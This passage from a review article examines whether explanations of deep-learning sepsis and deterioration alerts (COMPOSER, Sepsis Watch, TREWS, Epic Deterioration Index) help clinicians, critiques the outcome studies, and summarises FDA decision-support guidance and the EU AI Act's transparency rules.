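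None of these experiments settles how explanations change clinicians' decisions when they use a deep-learning early-warning score. A direct test would give one group of clinicians the ordinary chart, another the chart and the score, a third the score with trend lines, and a fourth the score with trend lines and attributions. Comparing the last two groups would show what attributions add to a good feature display, which is what a hospital needs to know when choosing between them. The test should use mostly false alerts, as occur on a ward, and the researchers should report results separately for true alerts, false alerts and missed patients.

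Such a trial would need far more people than researchers usually recruit. Suppose half of clinicians correctly dismiss a false alert when they see the score and trends, and adding attributions raises this to 65%. If each clinician judged one false alert, the trial would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Showing each person several alerts would reduce that number. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 human evaluations of explanations from clinical systems and found that they typically included fewer than 25 clinicians.

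## Explanations in hospital use and in regulation

Hospitals already use risk scores on real patients, some with explanations and some without. Researchers have studied four of these systems closely enough to compare what staff saw with what happened next.

| System | Type of model | What staff see | Who responds | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | neural network | alert with the model's top reasons | emergency nurses | deaths from sepsis, treatment |
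| Sepsis Watch | deep network | coloured card without reasons | rapid response nurses, who phone the doctor | users' views |
| TREWS | machine learning, other than a deep network | icon that opens a page with starred measurements | doctors and advanced practitioners | responses, time to antibiotics, deaths |
| Epic Deterioration Index | logistic regression | coloured risk band and main reason | rapid response team | team visits, deaths |

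A rapid response team consists of staff with critical-care skills who go to patients getting worse elsewhere in the hospital.

### COMPOSER: an alert with reasons

COMPOSER estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. UC San Diego Health switched it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score is above the threshold, a nurse who opens the chart sees an alert that warns of severe sepsis and lists the main factors behind the score. The nurse can reply that they do not suspect an infection, that tests or treatment are under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

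In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor about 55% of the time and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

In earlier tests, about one alert in five was right. If that held in daily use, about 47 of the 235 monthly alerts were right, but nurses passed on about 129. At least 82 of those calls, or about 44% of the false alerts, would then have concerned patients who did not develop sepsis. Some of these calls may still have been useful, because about half of the false alarms in the development data came from patients with a suspected infection or another serious problem. But these figures are not evidence that the listed reasons helped nurses filter out most false alerts.

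The outcome study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

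More than half of the 1.9-point reduction in the death rate comes from a forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The forecast is reasonable, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. But the raw fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, so the result depends heavily on the forecast being right. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

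The definition of sepsis may also have improved measured survival. Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, among other conditions. An alert that prompts staff to test and treat milder cases would add patients who were likely to survive anyway. The number of septic patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter could also explain the increase. The patients' median severity did not change, which counts against the idea that the alert added milder cases. The researchers did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

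### How COMPOSER withholds a score

COMPOSER can also decline to give a score, which may be more useful to a clinician than a ranking of features. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. The first part of the network condenses a patient's data into 40 numbers, an internal representation *H*. The developers stored two sets of these representations, one from patients about to develop sepsis and one from patients who were not. The software then measures how unusual a new patient is compared with each set:

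$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$

Each fraction is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and smaller if they don't, so a higher *η* means a more unusual patient. The next step finds the share of the *M* stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}.$$

COMPOSER gives the patient a risk score if *p* is above 0.05 for either set. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 80 of the others are at least as unusual as the patient, the *p* values are 0.03 and 0.08, and the patient gets a score. If the counts are 30 and 20, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate". Because the formula compares only directions, a patient with an extreme version of a familiar pattern can still get a score.

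Across six groups of patients, COMPOSER withheld between 14% and 25% of its hourly predictions. It withheld them about half as often in the hours before sepsis as at other times. In the typical group, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld in the hours before sepsis.

The benefit for false alarms is harder to judge. In intensive care at a second health system, COMPOSER had 85% fewer false alarms per hour than an ordinary neural network, yet precision was almost the same, at 24.3% and 23.0%. If both measures used the same count of alarms, true alarms would have fallen almost as much as false ones. That is impossible, because COMPOSER still flagged 79% of the hours before sepsis. The false-alarm rate and the precision must therefore use different counts, and the precision is closer to what a nurse would notice. The two networks differed in other ways, so withholding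 scores may not explain the whole reduction.

Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest separating cases with too much missing data, where a laboratory test might help, from cases that are unusual for other reasons. In San Diego, the alert fires only when a score exceeds the threshold, so neither low-scoring nor indeterminate patients trigger one. A nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert could therefore mistake an indeterminate patient for a low-risk one.

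Another part of the design affects what the top reasons mean. COMPOSER multiplies each measurement by a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$w = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right).$$

Here *δ* is the result's age in hours, and training sets *α* separately for each measurement. If *α* is 1, a new lactate result counts in full, a day-old one counts for 54% and a two-day-old one for 24%. The developers wanted to stop the network from directly using how often staff measure a patient, which depends on local habits. The network's top reasons should therefore reflect staff concern less than the Brisbane models' did, though length of stay is still an input.

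The San Diego team has since added a language model for patients whose scores fall in an uncertain range. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that the model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as a clot in the lung. Unlike a list of influential measurements, this gives a doctor specific alternatives to check at the bedside.

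### Sepsis Watch: a score without reasons

Duke University Hospital took the opposite approach with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that also predicts sepsis within four hours. Its display does not explain individual scores. Every emergency patient has a card on a tablet, colored yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Rapid response nurses elsewhere in the hospital monitor the cards, read the charts of patients whose cards are red or black, and phone the emergency doctor. The developers chose these nurses because an earlier system had left frontline staff tired of alerts, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

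For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses liked the application and considered it more accurate than the National Early Warning Score. The doctors trusted it less and mentioned false alarms and patients it had missed.

The missing explanations did cause difficulty. Doctors asked the nurses why a patient who did not look septic was at high risk, and the nurses could not tell them. Some nurses waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call, which left less time to act on the early warning.

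In practice, the nurses gave their own reasons. One described telling the doctor that a patient had come in with a cough and already had a lactate test and antibiotics, to show that this was not a "cold call". These are reasons to worry about the patient, and a doctor can check them, but they may have nothing to do with what changed the score. A doctor could easily mistake them for an explanation of the score.

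Without a display to consult, one doctor noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order the doctor placed for blood cultures, and concluded that the model gave cultures too much weight. The guess is plausible and matches how other models learn from orders that reflect staff concern. A faithful list of top factors could have supported or corrected it.

Duke's developers responded to the interviews mostly by changing the workflow around the model. Nurses no longer had to call doctors who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and they got more room for written comments. The developers also made the risk score's trend lines less prominent, although clinicians in other studies often ask for trends.

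The case shows that a hospital can put an unexplained score into daily use, but not that such a score is as good for patients as an explained one. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped design the programme. According to the acknowledgements in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Duke Health paid for the programme's development, validation and introduction. When Boussina and colleagues published their COMPOSER results in January 2024, they knew of no results on patient outcomes from Sepsis Watch.

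### TREWS: stars beside the measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) came from Johns Hopkins University, and the company Bayesian Health holds a licence to it. Its developers say it uses machine learning to look for different forms of sepsis in patients' measurements over time. A later review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, calls it a random forest, but the developers' studies do not.

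TREWS places an icon in the clinician's list of patients instead of interrupting with a pop-up. The linked page lists the measurements that the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaces one feature at a time with its population average and ranks the features by how much the predicted risk changes. The star doesn't show the direction of the change, so a starred value could have lowered the predicted risk.

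The method can also miss measurements when any one of them is enough to produce a high risk. Suppose a model predicts a high risk if either lactate or creatinine is abnormal. In a patient with both abnormalities, replacing only one leaves the predicted risk high, so the method gives neither a star, even though together they account for the whole alert.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS at a community hospital. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not believe that knowing the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at feature importance. Their trust came from watching the system at work, from colleagues' recommendations and from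 validation studies.

After feedback from staff at this hospital, the developers had set TREWS to alert only once there was a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians also had something to check. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Clinicians may be content without an explanation when the patient already shows a symptom, but an alert that comes before any symptom would be harder to accept and to verify.

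A larger study of how clinicians responded, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), covered 469,419 visits at five hospitals. TREWS flagged 31,591 of the visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The developers treat the 38% figure as a sign of high precision.

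Confirmation by a clinician who has just seen the alert is a weak standard, however, because confirmations that result from automation bias count as successes. The study also identified sepsis afterwards from the records. By that definition, 25% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, and only about half of the 10,644 confirmed alerts did. The other confirmed alerts may include sepsis that the definition missed, early cases in which treatment prevented organ damage, and patients whom a doctor misdiagnosed because of the alert. The study's data are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, and they include no measure of unnecessary antibiotic treatment.

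Clinicians also dismissed some correct alerts, more often when the patient lacked key symptoms and during evening and night shifts. A good explanation might help most in these cases, but the study did not test whether anyone had looked at the stars.

In the most cited result on TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. The researchers monitored 590,736 patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before antibiotics began, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. All 6,877 had an alert, so the comparison is between prompt and slow responses. Obvious sepsis is easier to confirm quickly, and a busy night can delay both the response to an alert and the rest of a patient's care. The researchers could adjust for what the records contained, but not for everything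 that makes a doctor respond slowly. Two of the developers, Henry and Saria, and the university are entitled to income from the licence.

### The Epic Deterioration Index: a team that comes automatically

The Epic Deterioration Index comes with Epic's widely used hospital records software. According to The Hospitalist, it is an ordinal logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of inputs to predict ordered levels of severity. Epic could in principle state exactly what each input adds to the sum, but the model is proprietary, so hospitals see only what Epic chooses to show.

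RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at 60, and a text message that gives the main reason for the alert. The message goes directly to the rapid response team, because the hospital decided not to rely on the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor to pass it on.

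*NEJM AI* published the outcome study in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier*, it covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so differences between the patients accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. The researchers attribute the rest to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls. One of them said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than from the algorithm itself.

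This account is believable because the index is a modest predictor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 over 542,983 hospital visits. A simple regression model whose alerts prompt an effective response may help patients more than a better neural network whose alerts nobody acts on.

### Why these studies do not isolate the explanation

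Each hospital decided whether to show explanations while also introducing a model, a new workflow and a lot of training. COMPOSER launched after about six months of preparation, which included surveys of nurses and trial alerts that doctors reviewed. If deaths then fell, the top reasons on the screen might have contributed, made no difference, or reduced the benefit. To isolate their effect, a study needs a comparison group of patients whose nurses have the same training and see the same alert without the reasons.

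Better study designs can show what an alert and the response to it achieve together, but they cannot separate the effects of the parts. Some randomised trials have compared sepsis alerts with usual care. In one trial of 598 emergency patients, an alert and a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. An earlier study of the Epic index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be alike except for the alert, but everyone above the threshold still got the whole intervention.

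Other studies have the same weakness as the TREWS comparison, in that staff decided which group a patient was in by acting on an alert or not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports cardiac arrests in 1.06% of patients whose alerts led to reassessment or treatment within 24 hours, against 2.07% of those whose alerts did not.

Deaths are also a poor measure for a trial of explanations, because the effect would probably be small. If 9.5% of patients with sepsis died when nurses saw the alert alone, and adding reasons lowered this to 9.0%, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of the two San Diego departments, enrolling both groups would take 36 years.

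Measuring nurses' decisions would give an answer much sooner. A hospital could randomly show or hide the reasons and measure the share of false alerts that nurses correctly dismiss. About 770 false alerts would be enough to detect a rise in this share from 40% to 50%, ignoring differences between nurses. San Diego would have that many in roughly four months. The laboratory experiments are a good reason to also count the correct alerts that nurses dismiss.

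### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals cannot rely on present explanation methods to give doctors the reassurance they want that a particular output is right. These methods describe the model's behaviour only roughly, and users must still decide whether the highlighted features make sense. In doing so, people tend to rely on what they already believe. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but for safety in use they recommend thorough validation in varied groups of patients. They point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol because there is evidence that it works, although its mechanism is only partly clear.

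The Epic Sepsis Model, a different product from the Deterioration Index, supports the argument that validation matters more than explanations. Independent researchers found that it caught only 33% of patients with sepsis and had a precision of 12%. A list of top factors could not have revealed the missed patients to a nurse, because they produced no alert to explain. The TREWS interviews also support the argument, since clinicians relied more on experience and validation than on the stars.

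Validation gives an average, which may not apply to the patient a clinician is treating. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are right. Eighty concern patients like those in the training data, and 19 of these are right (24%). The other 20 concern unusual patients, and only one is right (5%). The validated figure of 20% is too low for the first group and four times the actual rate for the second. Accuracy can differ as much between hospitals. In the meta-analysis of the Epic index, 97% of the variation in AUROC reflected real differences between studies, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

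The gap described in this reply is real, but attributions do not fill it. In the example, bars for breathing and lactate could look the same for a familiar patient and an unusual one. COMPOSER's test for unfamiliar cases and separate validation for groups such as transplant patients address the problem more directly. One TREWS user, an emergency doctor, wanted to know whether the validation group "looks like the patients that I'm treating". Better validation can partly answer that question about the individual patient.

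A list of top factors can still help a nurse notice a mistyped breathing rate during a shift, which validating the model cannot do. Ghassemi and colleagues are right that this is not enough reason to trust a model, and a hospital should not accept a display as a substitute for testing the model on its own patients. Catching such errors does justify showing the inputs, though a plain list of recent values might reveal the same errors.

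### The US test of independent review

US law asks about explanation indirectly. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices that measure the body, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out.
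2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails the test is not illegal, but it remains a device, and its maker may need the FDA's authorisation. The test therefore determines whether the FDA reviews a product, and does not require anyone to explain a neural network.

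FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA issued the current text on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. For the fourth criterion, according to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the product state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. The product should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, give the professional relevant facts about the patient, and point out what is known and unknown.

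A list of top factors, such as "breathing rate, pulse, lactate", would supply only part of the last item. It leaves out how well the model performs, whom the developers tested it on, and whether half the laboratory results are missing. It may not even fully show the basis of the score, since models that behave very differently can produce identical attributions. A NEWS2 chart comes much closer to doing so, because a nurse can reconstruct the whole calculation.

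For many early-warning scores, the speed of the decision will matter more than the display in determining whether the software is regulated as a device. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA now considers whether the software serves time-critical decisions and how automated it is, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A professional who has to act at once may have no time to review even a good explanation. Covington notes that the guidance leaves unclear which decisions count as time-critical, but an alert that summons a rapid response team very likely would. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, also lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the products that remain devices.

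The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards risk scores in other settings. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the FDA has deleted the 2022 version's statement that a risk score for a specific disease automatically fails the third criterion. The agency also says that it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if it meets the other criteria. A score that helps a doctor plan long-term treatment could benefit from this, but a sepsis alarm probably could not.

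### What the FDA has authorised

Two sepsis products have gone through FDA review as medical devices. The first was Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose SHAP values clinicians learned to read. Its performance data came from comparing its scores with patients' diagnoses and outcomes, not from testing the explanations.

The second product is Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, which the FDA cleared in a letter of 30 April (FDA, 2026). Bayesian Health (2026) announced this on 12 May as the first clearance for continuous AI sepsis monitoring. The monitor was cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Clearance therefore does not establish that the device saves lives or that any explanation on its screen is accurate.

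The clearance places the product in a class of software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Under FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), this software supplements other information, and clinicians must not use it alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. A list of top factors could help staff follow that instruction if it prompts them to check the patient's chart. It could equally make the alert more persuasive, and so make staff more likely to rely on it alone. Neither authorisation shows which effect occurs on a ward.

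### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses transparency more directly. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. This will usually include software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems separately as a high-risk use.

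Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, here hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, limitations and human oversight measures. They must also describe whether the system can provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A list of top factors would thus be one way to meet part of the duty, but it could not replace the accuracy figures or the limitations. The article does not prescribe attributions or any other explanation method.

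Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. A list that clinicians find convincing could make them less alert to that bias. Testing whether staff reject wrong alerts would give a developer better evidence of compliance than asking whether they like the display.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The right applies to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, so it could cover emergency triage but generally not a ward score that is high-risk only as a medical device. The explanation must describe the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Telling a patient that the score was based on pulse and lactate would not be enough, because the patient would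 still not know how the doctor used the score.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and developers preparing for the rules should therefore check the dates in the latest consolidated version of the Act.
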